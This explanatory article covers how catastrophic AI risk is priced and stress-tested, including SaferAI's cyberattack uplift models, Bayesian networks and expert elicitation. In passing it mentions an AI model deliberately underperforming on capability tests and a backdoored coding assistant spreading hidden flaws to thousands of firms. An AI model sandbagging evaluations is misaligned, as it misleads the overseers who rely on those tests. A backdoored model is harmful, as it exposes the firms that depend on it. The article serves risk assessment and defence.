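# Pricing catastrophic AI risk and stress-testing AI systems before deployment

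## What do pricing a catastrophe and stress-testing an AI system mean?

Pricing a catastrophe means putting a monetary value on a disaster before it happens, so that people can insure against it, spend money to prevent it, or weigh it against the gains from the activity that might cause it. Stress-testing means assuming that something has gone badly wrong and working out how a system or an institution would perform. Insurers have long priced fires, engineers have estimated the chance of reactor accidents, and bank supervisors run stress tests every year. Developers and regulators of advanced AI now borrow methods from all three fields. They have to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold a system, with little or no record of past losses from the harms that worry them most.

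### Scenarios, probabilities and losses

Both methods start from scenarios, which are specified chains of events from a cause to a harm. For example, a criminal group gains access to an AI system, uses it to find a flaw in widely used software, and shuts down the firms that run that software. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines the risk of an activity as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its severity, meaning the size of the loss if the scenario happens.

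The following example of such a list is invented, including all the figures. A developer is considering whether to release an AI system to a large number of firms. The release would bring benefits of $0.8 billion a year. The developer's analysts have listed three scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability in one year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | 10% | $0.1bn | $0.01bn |
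| Multi-firm cyber event | 1% | $10bn | $0.1bn |
| Societal catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1,000bn | $0.01bn to $1bn |
| Total | | | $0.12bn to $1.11bn |

The last column multiplies each scenario's probability by its loss. The expected loss of the deployment is the sum of these products, and because the probabilities are yearly, it is measured in money per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Here the total runs from $0.12 billion to $1.11 billion a year. This entire ninefold range comes from the probability of a societal catastrophe, which the analysts know least about. Doubling the probability of a contained incident would add only $0.01 billion, and doubling that of the cyber event would add $0.1 billion.

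Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and the table shows why. At the low end of its range, the societal catastrophe contributes $0.01 billion a year, the same as the contained incident, even though it is a trillion-dollar disaster and the incident is a modest loss expected about once a decade. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives the probability of losing at least any given amount. For the invented deployment, that probability is about 11% for any loss at all, about 1% for $10 billion or more, and somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for $1,000 billion. Tail risk is the risk at the far end of this curve, where losses are rare and extreme. If the probability falls slowly enough as losses grow (a fat tail), extreme losses can dominate the average.

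A list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a landmark 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, worried less about the accidents on its list than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts can add a last line called "other" and give it a probability as they do for the rest, starting from the evidence that no such event has occurred yet. This makes the list logically complete, but it adds one more weakly supported number. The invented deployment has no such line, so its expected loss is, if anything, too low.

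### Chance and ignorance

The 10% in the first row and the hundredfold range in the third express different kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and studying the die further will not remove it. Someone who has never examined the die may also wonder whether it is loaded. This ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred throws would remove most of it. Aven (2010) combines the two by defining a chance as a long-run frequency over many similar situations. Its value is usually unknown, so analysts use subjective probabilities to express their uncertainty about it.

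In the invented deployment, the 10% is the chance of a contained incident in a given year. About ten out of a hundred similar deployments would have one, and nobody could predict which ten. The range for the societal catastrophe reflects ignorance of the chance itself.

The economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer estimates the outcome and may also estimate how reliable that estimate is, but there are too few similar decisions on record to check either one.

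The reinsurer Gen Re has applied this distinction to AI using two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 20 marbles, one of them amber, so a bet on drawing amber has a known probability of 1 in 20 and a fair price. The other urn also holds 20 marbles, but it is made of frosted glass and nobody can make out their colours, so nobody can calculate a price for the same bet. Gen Re compares the failure of an AI model that many other systems depend on to a bet on the frosted urn. An insurer's software will still produce a figure for such a failure, but the figure comes from a distribution that was assumed rather than estimated.

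Kaplan and Garrick drew nearly the opposite lesson from missing data. For them a probability measures a state of confidence, and known frequencies are used to calibrate it. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view people can state a probability for an event that has never happened, and when data are scarce they have nothing else to use. Knight conceded that people do express their opinions as probabilities and act on them, and that in a single isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. But he denied that such a number measures any objective chance.

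The disagreement matters for the invented deployment. If the developer puts the probability of the societal catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $0.21 billion, well below the benefits. If a colleague puts it at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1.11 billion, well above them. Both have correctly stated how confident they are, and no existing record could show either to be wrong. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. The evidence does not justify any single probability distribution, so the choice calls for a decision rule that does not rely on one best guess.

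### Three meanings of "price"

The "price" of an AI catastrophe can mean any of three sums, which can differ widely for the same deployment.

The most familiar price for a risk is an insurance premium. In an example that Knight took from an earlier writer, champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to their customers. Insurance turns losses from house fires into a similar fixed cost by pooling many owners. The insurer charges the expected loss on its policies plus a risk load, which covers capital, uncertainty and profit. In a hypothetical example from Gen Re, 10,000 firms pay an average of $15,000 a year for cyber insurance, or $150 million in total. The insurer expects about 200 claims averaging $250,000, so its expected losses are $50 million.

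A premium reflects only the losses that the contract covers. Suppose an insurer covers losses from the invented deployment up to $1 billion a year. Its expected payout is $10 million for the contained incident, $10 million for the cyber event and at most $1 million for the societal catastrophe. The total stays between $20 million and $21 million across the range of probabilities for the catastrophe, because nearly all of the catastrophe's losses are above the cap and fall on people outside the contract. An insurer can therefore quote a fairly firm premium even though the deployment's expected harm to society is known only to within a factor of nine.

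"Price" can also mean a society's willingness to pay, which is the most it would pay to lower the probability of a catastrophe by a stated amount. If the probability in the invented deployment were 1 in 1,000 and a safety measure halved it, the expected loss would fall by $0.5 billion a year. A society might pay more than that because a trillion-dollar loss would hit many people at once and leave few able to help the rest. It might pay less if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

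Finally, the price can be the expected harm that a decision-maker subtracts from a deployment's benefits, even if no money changes hands. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a quantitative definition of risk so that people could weigh it along with all other costs and benefits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes risk models for the same purpose, to inform go/no-go decisions on developing and deploying AI. With expected harm subtracted, the invented deployment has a net benefit to society of $0.68 billion a year at the low end of the expected loss and a net cost of $0.31 billion a year at the high end. The net value changes sign within the range, so the developer cannot decide from this calculation alone whether to go ahead.

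### Stress tests and forecasts

Modern stress-testing comes largely from banking. In 2009 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, published *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision*, which described a stress test as an evaluation of a bank's financial position under a "severe but plausible" scenario to help the bank make decisions. By 2018, when it replaced that guidance with its *Stress testing principles*, the committee regarded stress tests as a core tool for supervisors as well as banks. AI systems can be tested in a similar way, though the results depend heavily on which scenarios the testers choose. For example, testers might assume that an attacker has taken over a customer's account, then measure what the AI system enables the attacker to do and how long the operator takes to cut off access.

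A stress test works out what would follow from a given scenario, without predicting that the scenario will happen. For its 2026 test of 32 large banks, the US Federal Reserve (2026) specified a severe global recession in which American unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. It said its scenarios "are not forecasts". The banks would lose nearly $708 billion in that recession and still keep enough capital to go on lending, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*.

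That $708 billion is the loss if the recession happens, so the expected loss also depends on how likely the recession is. A 1-in-50 chance would add about $14 billion to the expected loss, and a 1-in-500 chance would add about $1.4 billion. The stress test gives no reason to prefer either figure.

Some critics see this as a serious defect. Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, complained that tests without probabilities sit in "statistical purgatory". A scenario might bankrupt the bank yet be so unlikely that managers should ignore it, and he had heard that some firms ignored their stress tests for this reason. He proposed giving every scenario a probability, subjective if necessary, and including it in the bank's ordinary risk model to produce a single distribution of losses. Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran, in *Severe but plausible*, raised a similar complaint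 about the Federal Reserve's pandemic-era tests. If the scenarios are not reasonably plausible, banks hold capital against them that they could have lent out.

Pricing needs stress tests just as much. The Basel Committee found that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' risk models assumed that past statistical relationships would hold, and a long calm had left little sign of danger in the data. Even the banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings. The committee considered stress tests especially useful for new products that grow quickly and have little or no loss data, a description that fits AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AI the two kinds of work often proceed separately. Analysts then quantify whatever they have data for, while scenario writers leave out the probabilities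 needed to make a decision.

Berkowitz's remedy works best where people can roughly agree on the probability of the scenario, but the probability of a societal catastrophe is disputed. A stress test can still narrow the range of prices, because the price also depends on severity. Suppose tests on the invented deployment showed that operators could stop a catastrophe at $100 billion rather than $1,000 billion. The top of the expected-loss range would fall from $1.11 billion to $0.21 billion, even with no new information about the probability.

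### Why advanced AI is hard for both

Loss records for AI are scarce and hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues judged that there were too few reports of AI-specific incidents to support robust quantitative analysis. Existing records may show that an attack occurred without showing what the AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues point out, for instance, that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an AI system was involved. They also expect data on attacks made without AI to become harder to find as attackers use AI in their ordinary work. This would make it harder to establish a baseline for measuring uplift, the increase in risk that access to an AI system causes.

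The systems also change faster than evidence about them accumulates. An actuary can use twenty years of data on house fires because houses change slowly. Murray and colleagues note that the most thorough tests of AI, such as controlled studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, apply to one model and soon go out of date. More things can go wrong too. Engineers of reactors and aircraft can specify most failures in advance, whereas general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, and the harm they do depends on who uses them and what defences are in place. This makes Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line unusually important and hard to fill in for AI.

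Shared dependence on a few AI models causes a different problem because it undermines the pooling that insurance relies on. In Gen Re's hypothetical example, 4,000 of the 10,000 insured firms use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. Ordinary incidents at the insured firms happen separately and cost about $50 million a year on average, but the backdoor could affect all 4,000 firms at once. With a limit of $2 million on each policy, the insurer could owe $8 billion, more than fifty times its yearly premium income. Without knowing the probability of such an event, the insurer can calculate this maximum but not an expected loss.

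Stress-testers can miss the same event if they examine one customer at a time. A firm may show that it could recover from a backdoor within a week by calling in outside specialists, but it would also have to account for 3,999 other firms calling the same specialists that morning. Banks made a comparable mistake in their stress tests before 2008. The Basel Committee found that banks had underestimated how closely losses in different markets would move together and how much other institutions' reactions would amplify the first shock.

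## How is a disaster scenario turned into an expected loss?

Most AI disasters have no loss record, so analysts break each scenario into smaller events, estimate each one, and combine the estimates. This helps only if people can estimate the smaller events better than the whole scenario, and if the rules for combining the estimates match how the events depend on one another.

### From reactors to cyberattacks

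Reactor engineers first did this on a large scale in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues explain that the study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and works forward, branching wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

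Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails 1 in 100 times when needed. If the reactor overheats only when both pumps fail, the fault tree joins the failures with AND, and if the failures are unrelated, the probability of overheating is 1 in 10,000. If either failure is enough, the tree joins them with OR, and the probability is about 2 in 100.

Someone who uses an AI system to attack a company has to complete a series of steps. Analysts can treat those steps much as reactor engineers treat failures of pumps and valves, although an AI system has no comparable list of parts. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI published a six-step method for doing so. An analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into factors, estimates those factors without AI, picks indicators of an AI system's abilities, estimates how those abilities change the factors, and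 aggregates the results. Murray and colleagues intend the method for cyberattacks, weapons development, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

### Choosing and decomposing scenarios

The SaferAI team has tested the method most thoroughly on cyberattacks. It described each attack by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the type of attack. It divided actors into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers. It took targets from government lists of critical sectors, and vectors from an earlier analysis of real attempts to use AI in attacks. This gave 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

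*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios. To choose them, the team dropped unrealistic scenarios, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favoured attacks that were common in historical records. It then looked for cases in which AI could make attackers more capable, let them attack more often, or make a new kind of attack possible. It also grouped similar sectors, removed near-duplicates and excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. Because the team selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, the nine models can show how AI might make certain attacks worse, but not that it makes cyberattacks worse in general.

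Each scenario then becomes a product of four factors:

Expected loss per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal groups each attack four firms a year. Six percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. That makes 200 attacks, 12 successes and an expected loss of $60 million a year. An AI system then raises the number of groups, the attacks per group, the success rate and the cost of each success.

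| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 75 | 1.5-fold |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5-fold |
| Probability of success | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2-fold |
| Damage per success | $5m | $6m | 1.2-fold |
| Expected loss per year | $60m | $324m | 5.4-fold |

No factor more than doubles, but the increases multiply, so the expected loss rises 5.4-fold. A developer who measured only the attackers' chance of success would count $60 million of the increase in annual expected loss and miss the other $204 million.

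The probability of success usually needs to be broken down further. Suppose the attackers can get into a firm's network by sending a deceptive email, which works 25% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. They can try both and fail to get in only if neither works, so the OR rule puts their probability of getting in at 1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.40. They must then spread through the network (probability 0.5) and encrypt the firm's files (0.3). The attack needs all three steps, so under the AND rule its probability of success is 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. If AI raises the success rate of the emails to 50% and the probability of encrypting the files to 0.4, the probability of getting in rises to 0.60 and the probability that the whole attack succeeds rises to 0.12.

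The SaferAI method has another rule, CHOICE, for cases where trying one route rules out the other, for example because a second attempt would expose the attacker. If the groups without AI had to choose one way in and chose email, their chance of getting in would be 0.25 rather than 0.40. The expected loss would fall from $60 million to $37.5 million, even though the individual probabilities would stay the same.

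The steps in the nine cyber models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The modellers left out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. They also assumed each tactic either succeeds completely or fails, although a real intruder may get only part of the data or leave traces that make the next step harder.

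### Measuring what AI adds

The baseline describes a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For the cyber models, the team took figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. These sources have large gaps because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch false figures, but the team acknowledges that a reviewer who starts from a finished model may still stay too close to its numbers.

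Comparing a release with a world without AI can also overstate the loss it adds. If criminals in the invented case already had a rival system that raised the expected loss to $250 million, releasing the new one would add $74 million, not $264 million.

Before a system is released, nobody can observe how criminals would use it, so the method relies on indirect evidence called key risk indicators. These could include controlled studies in which people attempt a task with and without AI, or reports of past incidents. The team chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because developers can run them cheaply on every new system. They considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

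Experts then translate scores into probabilities. They suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate how likely criminals with that system are to complete a given step of the attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from benchmark performance to attack success. They estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way. Human specialists gave the estimates for one of the nine models, and AI systems playing the part of specialists gave them for the other eight.

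Phishing depends on social engineering, or manipulating people, which neither benchmark tests. An expert who estimates AI's effect on phishing therefore has to infer a system's skill at deceiving people from its skill at hacking software.

### Combining the estimates

Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and the difference matters for the average. For quantities such as the number of actors, the SaferAI team fits a curve with a lower limit, a most likely value and an upper limit. Its mean is

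(lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely number of criminal groups is 50, but it could be as low as 20 or as high as 200. The mean is then 70, and the baseline expected loss in the invented case rises from $60 million to $84 million. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would understate the expected loss because the true number of groups could be much further above 50 than below it.

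To combine the ranges, the team arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each event or quantity and arrows showing which nodes affect the probabilities of others. The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the loss, and it repeats this many times to produce a distribution of losses. Drawing from one expert at a time preserves the links between that person's answers. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect those attackers to succeed more often.

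The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how much the actual loss would vary by chance from year to year. Even if everyone knew the four factors in the invented case exactly, the 200 attempts would produce 12 successes only on average, and the number in a particular year could easily be 5 or 19. A 90% probability that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion is therefore not a 90% probability that next year's loss will exceed $1 billion. The curves also leave out the most extreme losses, which can matter more than all the losses they include.

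### What the nine cyber models found

The least capable attackers in the scenarios are hobbyists who send phishing emails. More capable criminals steal data, sell access to company networks, knock websites offline or hold firms' files to ransom. The most capable actors sabotage infrastructure or spy for a state. The ransomware and infrastructure attacks are each modeled with a small target and a large one, to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

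Murray and colleagues ran each model without AI and at two levels of AI ability. The lower level matched the best published results in October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's o3, using the company's coding tool, solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The higher level was saturation, at which an AI system reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and AI systems have again improved greatly since October 2025. The best ones now solve most of the tasks in many benchmarks from that time. The lower-level results are therefore out of date, and the saturation results are probably a better guide to what attackers with unrestricted access to a leading system could do today.

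At the October 2025 level, the expected loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in phishing by hobbyists. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks are least relevant to this scenario. At saturation, the estimates were significantly higher still. In the attack on large infrastructure, for example, the simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could not help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but that a system that saturated the benchmarks probably could.

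At the lower level, expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall may be statistical, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Suppose that in the invented case AI raises the most likely number of criminal groups from 50 to 55, but an expert gives limits of 40 and 80 instead of 20 and 200. The mean falls from 70 to about 57, even though the expert thinks more groups will probably take part.

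To explain the changes, the team divided each one among the four factors in proportion to the logarithms of their increases. Because the factors are multiplied together, using logarithms makes their shares add up to the whole change. In the invented case, the probability of success accounts for 41% of the rise, the number of actors and the number of attempts for 24% each, and damage for 11%. In the nine cyber models, no factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected limited infrastructure and the risk of detection to hold attackers back. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

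Evidence that AI opens up larger targets was mixed. In the ransomware models, successful attacks increased strongly against small firms but only modestly against large ones. In the infrastructure models, AI added more attackers targeting large facilities than small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities rose by less.

The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Human and simulated experts both estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and the humans predicted a much larger increase, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the uplift in the other eight scenarios. The human estimates were also lopsided. A minority of very high results pulled up the simulation's mean, so more than three-quarters of the results fell below it. In nearly all the models, the range of results widened as AI became more capable,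 and no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty.

For these reasons the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It considers them suitable for judging directions and priorities, such as which attacks defenders should worry about first. The models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, so a developer would also need to adjust the numbers for safeguards. If attackers in the invented case had only a one-in-four chance of getting past the safeguards, the extra $264 million a year would fall to $66 million.

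### Bands and wider networks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives up some detail to cover more risks. It starts from the AI system instead of a list of known attacks. Assessors work through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other systems, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm could follow if that factor were as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stayed the same. They also consider harms from incompetence, which a list of deliberate attacks would miss.

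Assessors then place each scenario in a severity band and a likelihood band instead of giving exact figures. The six severity bands range from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the nine likelihood bands range from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. Assessors can estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

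The probability bands are meant to avoid false precision about events that have never happened, but a decision may depend on where the probability falls within a band. For the societal catastrophe in the hypothetical deployment, a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 could be correct but too wide to determine whether the expected harm exceeds the benefits.

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues also reports the highest risk level for each area of the system, so that many mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one. The highest level works well as a warning, but it is not an expected loss. Twenty scenarios with an expected loss of $0.1 billion a year each add up to $2 billion a year, yet their highest risk level could be the same as that of a single such scenario. Another table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a decision-maker would need to read both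 this table and the highest risk levels.

Early in 2026 Krystal Jackson and another group of co-authors proposed using Bayesian networks to decide whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. Jackson and colleagues later wrote that the proposal models the wider system of attackers, AI capabilities and defences instead of following one attack from start to finish. It produces a probability that regulators or developers could tie to a response.

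Analysts can also update the estimates in a Bayesian network when new evidence arrives. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an AI system can find serious flaws in a certain type of software. A test would detect this ability 80% of the time if the system had it, and would give a false alarm 10% of the time if it did not. If the test comes back positive, the probability rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. Analysts can then update every other estimate in the network that depends on this ability. SaferAI's cyber models also use Bayesian networks, but simplified ones that calculate the overall chance of a successful attack and cannot answer every question about how one step affects the probability of another.

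The wider network needs far more numbers. A node with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a node with ten requires 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. For a deployment decision, SaferAI's approach gives an expected loss in dollars for a few scenarios, while the threshold proposal gives the probability that a broader threat has become unacceptable.

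### Missing pathways

A model's expected loss includes only the harms that someone put into the model. Engineers often allow for unknown causes with a leak term, which is the probability that an event happens even if none of the listed causes occurs. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. If the invented criminals had a 10% chance of getting in by some unlisted route, their overall chance would rise from 0.40 to 0.46, and the baseline expected loss would rise from $60 million to $69 million. The leak term covers causes missing from a single step, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line covers scenarios missing from the whole list, and it is just as hard to estimate.

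The selection favoured attacks with a history, so it also leaves out entire scenarios, such as an AI agent spreading an AI-driven worm through self-driving cars. The SaferAI team argues that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but much less so for a rare catastrophe, where one unprecedented event could cost more than all the familiar ones together. Multiplying a baseline by an uplift ratio also doesn't work for new attacks. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant's control systems, the baseline is zero, so the estimated risk is zero whatever the uplift.

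Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Leaving out some harms does lower the estimates, but other simplifications raise them. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. A total from the nine models could therefore be too low for cybercrime as a whole but too high for the nine attacks they cover.

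### Independence and false precision

The AND rule can badly underestimate the loss when the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half of the attempts in the invented case come from skilled groups, whose chances at the three steps are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and half come from unskilled groups, whose chances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06, or 6%. But the skilled groups succeed in 24% of their attempts and the unskilled ones in 0.4%, so the true average success rate is 12.2%. The expected loss is about $122 million, twice the original figure, even without any help from AI.

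The cyber models guard against this by asking experts how likely a step is to succeed given that the previous one did. In this example, most groups that get into a network are skilled, so the right probability for spreading through it is 0.65 instead of 0.5. Multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that every step succeeds. But experts have to work out how earlier successes change the mix of attackers, because a typical success rate from published data doesn't account for that change.

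The models also omit other links between factors. Attacks that succeed more often should attract more attackers, for example, but the cyber models do not connect the two. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five factors has ten possible pairwise links, and one with ten has 45, so modellers usually leave most of them out. If testers fail to draw out the AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the benchmark will be too low.

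Splitting a scenario into finer steps makes its mechanism clearer, but it can make the estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each of the four factors. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 5. With ten factors, these figures rise to about 3.6 and 58. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the same small step, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen. Under SaferAI's method, analysts therefore stop splitting a step when choosing the sub-steps would add more error than estimating the whole step directly. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified very detailed models.

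Detail is still useful for choosing between defences. In the invented case with AI, blocking every deceptive email would cut the attackers' chance of getting in from 0.60 to 0.20, which would cut the expected loss by two-thirds. The reduction would still be two-thirds if the analysts had misjudged the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, as long as the two probabilities were right.

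Researchers can also check some of the detailed estimates against events. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If they saw no increase, that would count against the model, though better defences could also explain it.

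## Where do the probabilities come from, and how reliable are they?

Analysts take probabilities from records of past events, from experiments and test scores, and from specialists' judgment. For rarer events, records and experiments are less conclusive, so risk models depend more on judgment.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Base rates, the frequencies of past events, give the best-supported probabilities when the event is common and conditions stay roughly the same. In the hypothetical deployment, the 10% chance of a contained incident could come from a record of similar incidents.

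If an event has never happened, the historical record gives only an upper limit on its probability. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets such a limit for biological weapons. These limits are loose because even an event with a 6% chance each year has about a 5% chance of not happening in 50 years. Fifty years without the event therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 6%. To rule out annual probabilities above 1 in 1,000, the top of the range for the societal catastrophe, analysts would need about 3,000 years without one under unchanged conditions.

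Incident records support weaker conclusions than base rates do. One well-documented attack proves that a route to harm exists, but estimating how often that route succeeds also requires a count of the people who tried it and failed.

Uplift studies are the best evidence for the effect of AI itself because they include a comparison group. Suppose 30% of volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI and 45% complete it with AI. That suggests a 1.5-fold uplift for one step, one system and one kind of user. But if each group had 50 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +34 percentage points. Some studies are also impossible to run. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic trial against espionage targets.

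SaferAI's cyber models use benchmark scores as evidence, but an expert still has to judge what those scores mean for the probability of an attack. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best systems solve nearly all the tasks, so Murray and colleagues avoided those that were already close to that point.

Expert judgment is the weakest of these sources, but it is the hardest to do without because it fills the gaps the others leave. The estimate for the societal catastrophe comes almost entirely from expert judgment, so it depends heavily on how analysts question the experts.

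### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's team used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set it out in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*:

1. **Investigate.** A varied group of experts studies the questions, and each member privately gives a first estimate.
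2. **Discuss.** The experts see how their answers compare. A facilitator helps them question one another's evidence and find out whether they read the question in the same way.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the final answers with a mathematical rule.

The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to produce agreement. The second round is private, which lets people change their minds, or refuse to, without deferring to the most senior person in the room.

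The order of the questions matters too. To estimate a quantity, such as the number of ransomware groups next year, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Starting with the extremes makes people consider evidence for them before settling on a best guess. An expert might answer 20, 200, 50 and 80%. If the expert is well calibrated, about eight out of ten ranges given with 80% confidence will contain the truth. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the last question, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a degree of belief.

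Researchers tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Discussion made the forecasts more accurate, and past performance on similar questions helped to identify the best experts. The outcomes of the tournament's questions were known soon enough for researchers to score the forecasts.

SaferAI departed from the guide in ways that could affect its results. It gave experts base rates and incident reports along with the questions, whereas Hemming and colleagues recommend keeping background material for the discussion, since people tend to stay close to the first number they see. It also fitted probability curves to the answers, and the guide offers no tested standard for doing this. The guide doesn't specify whether a "best guess" is an expert's average or most likely value, and SaferAI treated it as the most likely value. For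 lopsided answers such as 20, 50 and 200, where 50 is the best guess, the fitted curve has a mean well above 50, which is too high if the expert meant 50 as an average.

### Nine specialists and their simulated counterparts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single model of ransomware attacks on small firms. The model had ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates per person, with ranges and reasons. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, ran the discussion.

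Some answers show how hard the task was. One expert gave an estimate about a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for an AI system that could solve only the easiest benchmark task as for one that could solve the hardest. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they saw disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38.

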